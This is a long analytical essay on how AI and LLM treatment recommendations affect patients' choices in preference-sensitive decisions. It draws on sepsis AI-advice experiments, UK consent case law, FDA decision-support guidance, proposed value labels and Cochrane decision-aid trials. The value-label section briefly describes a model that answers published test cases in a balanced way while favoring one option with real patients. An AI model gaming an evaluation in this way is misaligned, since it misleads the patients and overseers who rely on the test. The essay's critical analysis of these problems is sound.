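Quill and Brody value a doctor's recommendation partly because it draws on personal experience with patients. An LLM has no such experience, so this part of their argument doesn't apply to it. It can't honestly answer "What would you do?", but it can say which treatment fits what the patient has told it.

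Admitting a bias may also give an adviser more influence. A study of prostate cancer consultations found that patients were more likely to trust surgeons who disclosed a bias (University of Utah Health, 2016). Angela Fagerlin, one of the researchers, thinks the surgeons meant well but that doctors should think such disclosures through. Disclosing a chatbot's leaning toward surgery might make its advice more persuasive, so developers would still need to reduce the leaning.

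### How strongly recommendations pull

The main argument against recommending a treatment is that people follow advice even when it doesn't suit them. Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, asked people to make hypothetical treatment decisions and found that a doctor's recommendation could lead them away from the treatment they would otherwise have preferred. Real patients might resist more, since it is easy to follow an imagined doctor's advice.

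Evidence suggests that patients often follow a doctor's recommendation over their own preferences. In *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) studied 257 men with early prostate cancer and found that the urologist's recommendation influenced treatment more than the man's own preference did. According to figures from Peter Ubel, one of the researchers, reported by the medical news site MDedge, 54% of the 118 men who wanted only active surveillance before their appointment went on to receive it. The other 46% presumably had treatment, the same share as among the 119 men who had no preference.

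Some of these men may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as learning that their cancer was riskier than they had thought. If so, the recommendation worked as it should. But this is unlikely to explain every case, since the men's earlier leanings made no difference to their treatment. Ubel still considers recommendations essential to the conversation, but thinks doctors often give them badly. He advises doctors to draw out the patient's view first, with a line such as "I'm the expert on medical facts, but you're the expert on you".

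### One recommendation or several options: the sepsis experiment

Perhaps a system could influence the decision less by naming several options, or only the ones to avoid. Researchers tested this on doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested their AI model on the records of 6,928 patients. For each patient, the model found 100 similar past patients and recommended the combination of fluids and vasopressors with the lowest death rate among them. The researchers estimated that its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions. But this advantage shrank significantly, and may have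 reversed, when the plausible treatments differed widely or the patient had abnormal results in many organ systems, which is when doctors most needed help.

They then gave 228 US critical care physicians between four and six written cases each, all based on complex real patients. For each case the physician chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice:

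- Recommended Treatment named the plan with the lowest estimated death rate.
- Options to Consider named the two or three plans with the lowest rates.
- Options to Avoid named the one to three plans with the highest rates.

Every physician also decided one randomly selected case with no advice. Before the experiment, five sepsis specialists who had not seen the model's output rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A plan counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. The table's last column is an estimate of how often physicians would have chosen an optimal plan if they had always followed the advice.

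| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference between the groups' actual choices was that physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). They also did better than physicians who saw options to consider (p = 0.14) or no advice (p = 0.077), but those differences could be due to chance. Neither of the other two kinds of advice made a clear difference compared with no advice. Even the significant result is uncertain, because the same comparison only just reached significance (p = 0.049) in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which used the full seven-point ratings. The experiment therefore doesn't show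 that any kind of AI advice improved decisions, but it is evidence against the common assumption that less directive advice protects a doctor's judgment.

The single recommendation was often poor, and physicians would have done much worse by always following it than by working alone. They seem to have done better by adapting it, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who chose a plan next to it were far more likely to make an optimal choice than those who chose one further away. Physicians who saw several options tended to pick one of them whether or not the options were good. One wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". In the group that saw options to avoid, 23 physicians commented that they would rather know what to do.

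These results transfer only partly to preference-sensitive decisions. The specialists could rate the sepsis plans because everyone wanted the patient to survive and recover, but no panel could rate mastectomy above lumpectomy for all women. The users were also physicians, most of whom rated themselves experts in treating sepsis, and they had the training to recognize a weak plan. Patients reading a chatbot's reply usually lack that training. A physician choosing among 14 plans can follow part of the advice by moving to a similar plan, but a woman choosing between two operations has no such option.

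A system's recommendation probably influences patients at least as much as it influences physicians. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. When the choice depends on values, some patients who switch to the recommended treatment will end up with one that suits them worse.

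### When the output shows no clear winner

Doctors can also conclude from AI output that there is no single right answer. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 doctors training in critical care to think aloud while deciding four sepsis cases, three of them with help from the same kind of model. Participants rarely considered several workable plans on their own. When the output showed no meaningful difference between plans, or no consensus among past clinicians, some recognized clinical equipoise, and one concluded that there was "probably not one right answer".

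This is encouraging, but some of the doctors took the lack of a difference as permission to follow their usual practice. That is reasonable when choosing fluids for an unconscious patient, but in a preference-sensitive decision it would put the doctor's habits ahead of the patient's wishes. A display that shows two treatments to be close should therefore also prompt for the patient's preferences.

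The doctors may also have read too much into the output. The model compared plans among 100 similar patients and flagged only statistically significant differences. If those patients were split evenly between two plans and about 20% died, the margin of error on the difference in death rates would be about 16 percentage points either way. "No significant difference" would then mean nobody knows which plan is better, yet one participant took the output to mean that the choice "wouldn't have changed much".

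Participants treated information about what other people chose as a recommendation, and some dropped a plan after seeing that few past clinicians had used it. A chatbot that tells a patient what most people in her position choose could influence her in the same way while appearing only to report a fact.

### Recommending on a condition

A middle course is for the system to ask about the patient's values and then give advice that names the value it depends on, such as "if avoiding surgery matters most to you, choose conservative care". This differs from a conditional recommendation under GRADE, the rating system for guidelines, where "conditional" means that the recommendation is weaker.

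That example has a flaw. With only two options, it tells a patient who wants to avoid surgery to avoid surgery. The condition should be about outcomes, and it should include the size of the trade-off, because what matters most to someone doesn't settle how much she would give up for it. In the worked example, the advice could read:

> Compared with conservative care, surgery relieves about 30 more people in every 100 and leaves 9 more with lasting harm. Surgery fits you better if that harm seems less than one and a half times as bad as the relief is good, and conservative care fits you better if it seems more than five times as bad. Between those points, the better choice depends on how much surgery helps, which is still uncertain from the studies.

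This gives a patient who wants advice something to go on and shows her where the advice would change. She can also spot and correct a mistake in it, for example if the system wrongly adds "you told me that lasting harm worries you most."

Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, make a similar case from 21 published sources. They argue that AI may help a patient identify her priorities but must not replace her own account of them while she can give one. They also argue that patients should know when a system's output was a reason for selecting, excluding or prioritizing an option, and be able to question both the output and the goal behind it. The framework is untested, and one researcher coded all the sources. In one of those sources, researchers asked ten LLMs "Are you sure?" without giving them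 any new information, and the models' diagnoses became less accurate overall. A better way for a patient to challenge advice is to change a stated priority and see whether the advice changes.

If the system names a treatment before asking about the patient's values, the patient's answers may shift toward that treatment. Even when it asks first, any bias in its questions carries over into a conditional recommendation. The advice should also always present both treatments and the values that favor each, because giving only the one that matches the patient's answers is an ordinary recommendation with a reason attached.

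An LLM may also include a condition in its answer and then fail to apply it. A safer design would have a simple rule match the patient's values to the outcomes and use the LLM only to explain the result.

The system also has to recognize when it has no basis for advice. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of LLMs against Australian clinical policy, includes five questions about immunization on which the guideline makes no recommendation. When the models answered without the guideline text, 115 of 140 answers (82.1%) gave a directive anyway. The test pairs each open question with a settled one and gives credit only if a model holds back on the open question and commits on the settled one, so a model can't score well by never committing. Models did both in 23 of 140 pairs, so nearly all of the 25 answers that held back were paired with a firm answer to the settled question. Five questions on one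 subject are a small sample, and they concern missing evidence, not patients' values. Still, a model that gives firm advice when evidence is missing will probably do the same when it doesn't know the patient's preference.

The system should sometimes make a plain recommendation. If one treatment does better on every outcome the patient might care about, the system should tell her so. A patient who has seen the options and still asks for a single answer should also get one, with an explanation of which priority it rests on and what would change it. Refusing would leave her in the position that Quill and Brody criticize. If her answers put her near the point where the two treatments are equal, the system should tell her that neither fits her clearly better and that her doctor may be able to help her think it through.

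None of these experiments tested conditional recommendations on patients. A trial could ask patients about their values, then randomly assign them to see the outcomes alone, the outcomes with a plain recommendation, or the outcomes with a conditional one. Researchers could then count how many patients in each group chose the treatment that fit their earlier answers. They would need to report results separately for patients whose values matched the recommendation and those whose values did not, because an average could hide the second group's results.

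## What do the law and regulators require?

In the UK, a doctor may recommend a treatment but must also tell the patient about the reasonable alternatives. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). In the US, informed consent is mostly a matter of state law. The federal government has influence through what Medicare pays for and which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

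### The duty to disclose alternatives

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. When a diabetic mother gives birth vaginally, the chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck is 9–10%. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this risk, although Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan thought that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulder did get stuck, and a lack of oxygen during the 12 minutes before his delivery left him with cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean would have prevented the injury.

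Montgomery lost in the lower courts, which applied the older Bolam test. Under that test, a doctor who did not disclose a risk was normally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would not have disclosed it either. The UK Supreme Court abandoned the test for advice about treatment risks and alternatives. Doctors must now take reasonable care to ensure that a patient knows about the material risks of the recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would.

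The judges also argued that how much a doctor tells patients doesn't depend on medical knowledge, so the old test could excuse differences in practice that came only from how much doctors respected patients' right to decide.

The judges held that the materiality of a risk cannot be reduced to percentages, because it also depends on what the outcome would mean for the patient's life. The lower courts had concentrated on the small chance of grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court considered the risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck, which is itself an emergency that can injure the mother and require traumatic procedures. Software that reported only the chance of lasting harm to the baby would have left out this 9–10% risk, which decided the case.

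The trial judge had also thought McLellan had no duty to explain the risk because Montgomery expressed a general worry and did not ask about specific risks. The Supreme Court found that McLellan should have told her anyway. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, many models left out the approved drug for binge-eating disorder unless the patient asked about medication. A doctor who mentioned a reasonable treatment only when asked could breach the duty.

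The doctor also has to discuss the options in a way the patient can follow. Giving the patient a full table, "bombarding" her with technical information or routinely collecting a signature is not enough to meet this duty. Once the patient knows the case for and against each option, the doctor may still explain why one seems medically preferable.

The judges acknowledged objections, among them that appointments are short and that some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear about every risk. They replied that patients may decline the information, and that a legal duty requires even hurried doctors to stop and talk. Doctors may also withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health, but not merely to prevent a choice they disagree with.

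### Who decides which alternatives are reasonable?

The next major case was the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after his second discharge, and his family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option.

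The family's lawyers wanted judges to decide which alternatives are reasonable, taking into account what a patient would consider significant. They argued that a doctor's view of what is suitable contains a value judgment that the patient may not share. The court rejected this and applied the Bolam test instead. In the court's example, a diagnosis has ten possible treatments and a doctor judges only four of them reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports her judgment, she need not mention the other six. She must tell the patient about the four, and about the option of no treatment if that is reasonable, including the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each.

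The judges thought the family's rule would force doctors to describe treatments they considered unsuitable, overload patients, and leave doctors guessing what a court might later decide. These are good reasons for letting doctors exclude treatments that are dangerous or don't work, but weaker ones for letting a doctor exclude an option because of how she weighs its outcomes. In the earlier worked example, a surgeon who minds lasting harm less than some patients do might see conservative care as a poor choice for anyone.

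The requirement that responsible colleagues support the doctor's judgment limits this problem. A surgeon who merely prefers mastectomy would still have to mention lumpectomy, because preferring one operation doesn't make the other unreasonable. But when responsible doctors disagree about whether a treatment is reasonable, a doctor who thinks it isn't need not mention it, even if she knows that others offer it. Two patients with the same illness may therefore be told about different options, depending on which doctor they see.

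### When software compiles the list

Neither case involved AI, and both concerned the duties of doctors, so their consequences for software are a matter of inference.

An AI that lists treatments for a doctor does at least part of the narrowing from ten options to four. Suppose it shows her three and leaves out a fourth that she would have considered reasonable. If she tells the patient about only those three, nobody with clinical training has judged the fourth unsuitable. A court might still excuse her if responsible doctors would also have left out the fourth, but otherwise her defense would be weak. A safer system would show the doctor every treatment it had considered and its reason for dropping any of them, so that she could restore one before talking to the patient.

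Listing all ten for the patient would not be a good solution. The UK Supreme Court agreed with the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, that too much information can be as unhelpful as too little.

A system also shouldn't shorten the list of reasonable treatments to fit what it has learned about the patient's values. The court decided that a doctor should by default tell even an uninterested patient about all of them, though she can ask for more or less. An estimate of her priorities can support a recommendation but doesn't justify hiding the options that fit her less well. Sengupta and Panda's robust dominance rule, which drops some treatments automatically, is safe if the dropped treatment is worse on every outcome. If the rule drops a treatment based on the system's guess about her values, she could lose a reasonable alternative without knowing it.

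Patients who use chatbots may also bring up options their doctor would not have raised. Even before *Montgomery*, British judges expected a doctor to answer a specific question about risks truthfully and as fully as the patient required. A chatbot that mentions a treatment can therefore lead to a discussion that the doctor had no duty to start.

### Washington's certified decision aids

Washington State gives clinicians a legal incentive to use decision aids. A signed consent form there counts as initial evidence that the patient gave informed consent, and a patient who disputes this must show that she probably did not. Under a 2007 law, she must instead meet the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence if she and her clinician used a certified decision aid and she signed an acknowledgment of shared decision making.

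The state's Health Care Authority certifies the aids under criteria that draw on the IPDAS standards. It certified the first ones, for maternity care, in 2016. Clinicians don't have to use them, and a patient can't cite a clinician's failure to use one as evidence that she did not give informed consent. The number of certified aids is therefore a poor measure of how often patients see one.

An LLM that writes a new answer for each patient would be hard to certify, because reviewers can assess only a sample of what it might write. A developer could more easily get a fixed table of options and outcomes certified, then use the LLM to answer questions about it. But the certificate would not cover the LLM's answers, which could still favor one option.

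### Medicare's shared decision making rules

Medicare makes shared decision making a condition of payment for some services. When it began covering CT scans to screen for lung cancer in 2015, it required a counseling visit with a decision aid before the first scan. It kept this requirement when it widened eligibility in 2022. In 2018 it required a similar conversation for many patients receiving an implanted defibrillator to prevent a first dangerous heart rhythm.

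A 2016 rule covers a device that closes off a pouch in the heart where clots can form. The patient must talk with a doctor who doesn't perform the procedure, which reduces the influence of a specialist's own preference. The rule also requires a decision tool about blood-thinning drugs, the main alternative, but the tool doesn't have to describe the device in equal detail, so requiring it doesn't by itself ensure a balanced comparison.

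The evidence on compliance mostly concerns lung screening, and it is discouraging. Goodwin and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2019 that fewer than one in ten Medicare patients screened in 2016 had a billing record of the required visit, though some doctors may have had the conversation without billing for it separately. In the same journal in 2018, Brenner and colleagues analyzed 14 recorded conversations about lung screening. Doctors spent about a minute on the subject on average, hardly mentioned harms, and showed no sign of using a decision aid. Both studies describe the early years of the rule, and 14 conversations are too few to give a national rate, but the findings show that a payment rule does not guarantee the conversation it requires.

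AI could help by preparing the patient beforehand and reminding the doctor to ask what matters to the patient. It could also make it easier to complete the paperwork without a real discussion, for instance by drafting a note that records shared decision making when the doctor mentioned the choice for only a minute. An auditor who checked only the notes would not notice that the discussion was missing.

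### How the FDA treats a directive and a list

In the US, software that helps doctors choose treatments may count as a medical device, which can require FDA review before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
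3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, makes a minor correction to the January 6 version, which replaced guidance from 2022. The document isn't legally binding, but developers can use it to see what the agency intends to enforce.

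Under the third criterion, software that gives a professional a list of treatments can pass, even if it ranks them. One of the FDA's examples is a prioritized list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Software that gives a specific treatment directive fails, because the FDA considers that it directs the professional's judgment instead of supporting it.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a legal commentary by Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), explains that the 2026 revision removed the 2022 wording that classed software as a device if it gave a single selected output instead of a list. A single output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency made these changes without asking for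 public comment and can withdraw this leniency later.

| Output | Shown to a health professional | Shown to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or unranked | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device |
| Single recommendation, only one appropriate option | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if it meets the other criteria | Device |
| Single recommendation, several appropriate options | Device | Device |

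On a plain reading, when mastectomy and lumpectomy are both suitable, software that listed both could avoid device regulation, but software that directed the surgeon to perform a mastectomy would get no leniency.

One of the FDA's examples makes this less certain. The agency would not enforce the rules against software that recommends a single pathway for a patient with chronic low back pain, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. Back surgery rates differ widely between US regions, so it is odd to assume that only one path is right. A referral isn't an operation, and a professional has to review the recommendation. A referred patient can also still discuss surgery with the specialist, but one sent to conservative care may never have that discussion.

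The treatment of ranked lists also doesn't resolve McDougall's concern about Watson. A list ordered by disease-free survival can pass the third criterion as easily as one ordered by the patient's priorities. The fourth criterion helps somewhat. The FDA accepts a ranked list of cancer drugs if it comes with the basis for the ranking and the supporting studies. It rejects a list of depression treatments that doesn't give the full studies or identify which studies best match the patient. A doctor who can see that survival set the order can question it, but developers don't have to base the order on what the patient wants.

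Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The FDA removed urgency from the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth, as two of its officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm in the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

Software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, even if it would be exempt when shown to a doctor. The exclusion Congress wrote covers only software for health professionals, who are better able to check advice. In a preference-sensitive decision, though, the patient has to weigh the outcomes. The FDA supports wider access to patient tools and points to older policies under which it does not actively regulate some low-risk software. Device status depends on what a developer intends its software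 to do, so it is unclear how far the rules reach a general chatbot that people happen to ask about treatment.

### A proposal for value labels

None of these rules requires a developer to disclose which way a system leans. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper in *NEJM AI* from a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, proposes "Values In the Model" labels to fill this gap. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, the paper came out of RAISE, a project on responsible AI in health care. Harvard Medical School describes a framework for testing AI systems' values as central to the project's 2025 conference.

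The proposal gives the example of a 60-year-old man with low back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan, while an insurer's system recommends waiting. Doctors could defend either answer, but the man can't see that money may have influenced the recommendation he gets.

A label would show whether a system tends toward aggressive or conservative treatment, how it weighs a patient's autonomy against preventing harm, and how much it prioritizes saving resources. It would also disclose whether anyone had trained or instructed the system to favor a party, such as a hospital that profits from more procedures.

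Developers would supply the information about design. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would help validate the cases, and their answers would serve as reference points. A label might then show that a system's answers usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. The results would be more credible if someone other than the developer ran the tests.

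The Basu pilot described earlier was an attempt to supply the first data for such labels. Other studies show that reliable labels would be hard to produce. VALUEPRISM's results shifted when other physicians scored the cases and when OpenAI updated GPT, so a label could depend on who did the scoring, and each update would require a new label. Instructions can also change a system's values, so testers would have to examine the product that patients and doctors use, including the hospital's or insurer's instructions, and not only the underlying model.

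Labels could also mislead patients. A woman who reads that a system is "conservative" still doesn't know whether it has fairly described the two operations she is choosing between, and her priorities may differ from those of most patients. Disclosure might make her trust the advice more, as it did when surgeons told men with prostate cancer about their own bias. The labels would probably be more useful to hospitals choosing between systems. A hospital could compare many products on the same cases and ask a developer to correct a leaning before the system was used with any patient.

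The test cases would also become less reliable over time, because developers may train new models on a widely used library, deliberately or not. A model could then give balanced answers to the published cases while still favoring one option with real patients. The proposal therefore calls for updating the cases regularly and logging what systems recommend in practice.

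## What do trials of decision aids show?

Washington's certificates and Medicare's payment rules are both based on the assumption that decision aids improve decisions. More than 200 randomized trials have tested this, mostly with booklets, videos and websites that involve no AI. Researchers can't simply count how many patients chose the right treatment, because no option is right for everyone.

### Measuring a decision with no correct answer

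Trials of decision aids mainly measure how well prepared patients were to choose. The most common measure is a knowledge test, scored as the percentage of correct answers. Researchers base the questions on the information in the aid, so some improvement is almost guaranteed among people who have read it. That improvement still matters if the questions cover facts patients need, because teaching those facts is a large part of an aid's purpose.

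Accuracy of risk perception is the share of patients whose estimate of an outcome's chance agrees with the evidence. For example, a man with early prostate cancer who thinks that half of men like him will die of it within 15 years would count as inaccurate, because about 3 in 100 did in the ProtecT trial.

Researchers usually measure decisional conflict with the Decisional Conflict Scale, on which patients report whether they feel uncertain, uninformed, unclear about their values or unsupported. Scores run from 0 (no conflict) to 100. People who score 25 or less tend to go through with their decision, while people who score above about 38 tend to put it off. Because the scale records feelings, it can miss patients who are misinformed without knowing it. The heart patients who wrongly thought that a procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack may have felt well informed.

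Trials measure regret with a five-question scale that patients complete weeks or months later. Regret is a poor guide to the quality of a decision, because a patient can choose sensibly and still regret an unlucky outcome. The scale can also miss a silent misdiagnosis. In Mulley and colleagues' example, Susan might have reported no regret about her mastectomy if she had never heard about hormone therapy from her friend.

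### How researchers calculate concordance

Values-choice concordance, the match between patients' values and the option they choose, comes closest to what a decision aid is meant to improve, but trials calculate it in different ways. In the previous version of a large Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found ten trials that combined concordance with knowledge.

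Eight of the ten trials used a questionnaire called the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Informed Choice. On this measure, a patient makes an informed choice if she scores above the midpoint on a knowledge test and her choice agrees with her attitude. For a screening test, that means taking it if her attitude is favorable and declining it if not. Another trial required at least 60% on the knowledge test and compared patients' choices with their ratings of the importance of three values. The last required at least 66% and used a statistical model to judge the match.

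A patient who answers 55% of the questions correctly and chooses in line with her values has made a good decision by the first measure but not by the other two.

The statistical method has a deeper problem. Dowie and Kaltoft, in *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept*, describe how it works in a questionnaire for breast cancer surgery, which has 15 knowledge questions and 8 about the woman's goals and concerns. Researchers fit a logistic regression, the same kind of formula that VALUEPRISM used:

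ln(p / (1 − p)) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>8</sub>x<sub>8</sub>

Here the x's are a woman's answers about her goals, and p is the chance that a woman with those answers had a mastectomy. If p is above one half and she had a mastectomy, her treatment matches her values.

The weights (the b's) come from the treatments that women actually received, so the method uses usual practice as the standard. Suppose that 97 of 100 women in a town had a mastectomy because the surgeon offered nothing else. The model would predict a mastectomy for nearly everyone, and about 97% of the women would count as having received the treatment they wanted. Data from many hospitals would reduce the problem, unless the surgeons there shared the same habit.

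A mismatch between a patient's stated preferences and her treatment choice isn't always a mistake. A woman may rate keeping her breast as very important, then change her mind for good reasons after learning about radiotherapy. A researcher who compares her first answers with her final choice would record a failure. And if two treatments are on a par for her, either one fits, but researchers using any of these methods will classify one of the treatments as wrong.

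### What 209 trials found

The current (2024) version of the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, pooled 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. The aids covered 71 decisions, including heart treatments, cancer screening and joint replacement. The trials compared them with usual care, which could mean general information, a guideline summary, or nothing. The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals and the reviewers' GRADE ratings of certainty.

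| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | In plain words | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 (10.6 to 13.2) | Two or three more right answers on a 20-question test | High |
| Accurate risk perception | 1.94 times as common (1.61 to 2.34) | 52 people in 100 judge the risks correctly instead of 27 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 (7.7 to 12.3) | People feel better informed | High |
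| Feeling unclear about values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 (6.0 to 9.7) | People feel clearer about what matters to them | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as common (0.59 to 0.88) | 18 people in 100 do so instead of 25 | High |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as common (1.44 to 2.13) | 56 people in 100 make one instead of 32 | Moderate |
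| Regret | 1.2 points lower out of 100 (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | No clear difference | High |

The usual-care figure of 27 in 100 comes from the 2017 version. The figures of 25 and 32 are only illustrations, because the number of people who benefit depends on how many would have done well without the aid.

Consultations took 1.5 minutes longer when the doctor and patient used a decision aid together. A doctor who did this with 20 patients a day would need an extra half hour. When patients used the aid beforehand, visits were no longer on average, though that result comes from only five trials with 420 people.

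Patients usually know whether they have been given an aid, which may affect how they answer questions about their feelings. The reviewers could not judge blinding in 161 of the trials because the reporting was too poor. Knowledge and risk perception are less open to this problem, and the gains in both are large and consistent enough that it seems safe to believe them.

The concordance result deserves more caution. Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it, and Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary for the public, gives this as the reason for the moderate rating. The outcome also combines knowledge with fit, so it can improve when only knowledge does. Suppose that 80% of patients choose in line with their values whether or not they get an aid, and that the aid raises the share who pass the knowledge test from 40% to 70%. If passing the test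 and choosing in line with one's values are unrelated, the share who do both rises from 32% (0.8 × 0.4) to 56% (0.8 × 0.7). The ratio is 1.75, the same as the review's, even though the aid did not increase the number of patients whose treatment fit their values.

In the 2017 review, six trials measured the match between values and choice without counting knowledge, and none found a lasting overall difference between the groups. Six trials are too few to conclude that aids don't improve the match, especially as some found signs of improvement. In one trial, among men who used an aid, those who declined a PSA test were less worried about prostate cancer than those who asked for it. In the usual-care group, men who had the test and men who declined it were about equally worried. So the aid may have helped men act on their concerns, even though the trial found no overall difference in how well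 choices matched values.

### Health, adherence and cost

No trial in the 2017 review measured preference-linked health outcomes, the review's term for whether patients got the results they wanted and avoided the ones they most wanted to avoid. The 2024 review planned to include these outcomes, but its main results contain no estimate for them.

Most trials that measured patients' health found no clear effect from decision aids. Eleven trials in the 2017 review used general health questionnaires, and few found any difference. Seven others recorded outcomes such as deaths, strokes, pain or blood sugar, and none found a significant difference.

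That is roughly what one should expect if the options are close overall and differ mainly in which outcomes they deliver. In the earlier example, surgery relieves 90 of 100 patients and harms 10, while conservative care relieves 60 and harms 1. Suppose that half the patients think the harm is as bad as the relief is good (c = 1) and the other half think it is six times as bad (c = 6). Without an aid, doctors give half the patients surgery and half conservative care, regardless of the patients' values. With an aid, all the patients with c = 1 have surgery and all those with c = 6 have conservative care.

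| Per 100 patients | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Had surgery | 50 | 50 |
| Symptoms relieved | 75 | 75 |
| Lasting harm | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average value to the patients themselves | 0.56 | 0.67 |

A trial that counted relief and harm would show no effect, even though the patients are better off by their own standards. Their gain is about as large as if 11 more people in every 100 had been relieved at no extra risk. To measure it, researchers would have to ask each patient beforehand how she weighs the outcomes and then score her results with her own weights.

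A useless aid would also leave patients' health unchanged, so finding no change in health isn't evidence that aids work. It shows only that aids improve patients' knowledge without seeming to worsen their health.

The evidence on adherence, meaning whether people stick with what they chose, is thin. Ten trials in the 2017 review measured whether patients kept to their original choice. Two found an improvement and eight found no difference. In one of the two, 68% of people with diabetes who used an aid had kept to their decision about insulin six months later, compared with 56% of those who did not use one. Ten trials measured whether patients kept up the treatment itself. Two found an improvement, one found slightly worse adherence, and seven found no difference.

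Only eight trials looked at cost or the use of services. In the most favorable, on treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding, the average cost per woman over two years was $1,566 with an aid and coaching from a nurse, $2,026 with the aid alone and $2,751 with usual care. Most of the others found little difference in total costs, apart from the price of the video equipment in two older trials. The 2024 reviewers still list adherence, cost and the use of services as questions for further studies.

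### Do patients choose different treatments?

Decision aids sometimes change which treatment people choose. In the 2017 review, people who used an aid were 0.86 times as likely to choose major elective surgery (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00, 18 trials). If 50 of 100 patients would otherwise have had an operation, about 43 would have one after using the aid. The estimated effect was larger in the 2014 version of the review, which found a ratio of 0.79 across 15 trials. The 2017 result reached statistical significance only when the reviewers removed a trial of women with gene variants that greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. In that trial, the aid more than doubled the share who chose to have their breasts removed as a precaution.

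The effect of decision aids on what patients choose depends on the decision. Aids reduced PSA testing by 12%, but in four small trials they increased the number of people with diabetes who started a new drug by 65%. In one trial, they cut the number of women choosing mastectomy by 74%. For many other decisions, including whether to take drugs for high blood pressure or have chemotherapy for breast cancer, trials found no clear change.

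### The Group Health study

The best-known evidence that decision aids reduce surgery comes from outside these trials. Group Health, a Seattle health system, paid its doctors a salary with no bonus for doing more procedures. In 2009 it began giving patients video decision aids for a range of elective operations. According to Group Health Research Institute's *Introducing decision aids may lower surgery for arthritis* (2012), David Arterburn and colleagues compared 9,515 patients with hip or knee arthritis before and after Group Health introduced the videos. Over six months, the hip replacement rate was 26% lower in the later period and the knee replacement rate was 38% lower. Costs fell by 21% for hip patients and 12% for knee patients, according to the Commonwealth Fund, the study's main funder.

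Nobody randomized these patients, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall in surgery. Something else probably did, because the trade news site Fierce Healthcare reports that only 41% of eligible hip patients and 28% of eligible knee patients used a video. If those patients would otherwise have been as likely as the rest to have surgery, knee replacements would have fallen by only 28% even if every one of them had refused it, which is less than the actual fall. For hips, the videos would have had to cut surgery among viewers by about 63% (26/41) to produce the whole 26% fall.

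Staff may have given the videos mainly to people close to having surgery, which would make a larger effect possible. Doctors may also have changed how they worked, since surgeons at Group Health saw the videos too, and managers there believed the program had altered how staff dealt with patients. If so, the study is better evidence about a health system reorganized around patients' choices than about the videos alone. The aids' developers also helped pay for the program, although the main research funding came from elsewhere.

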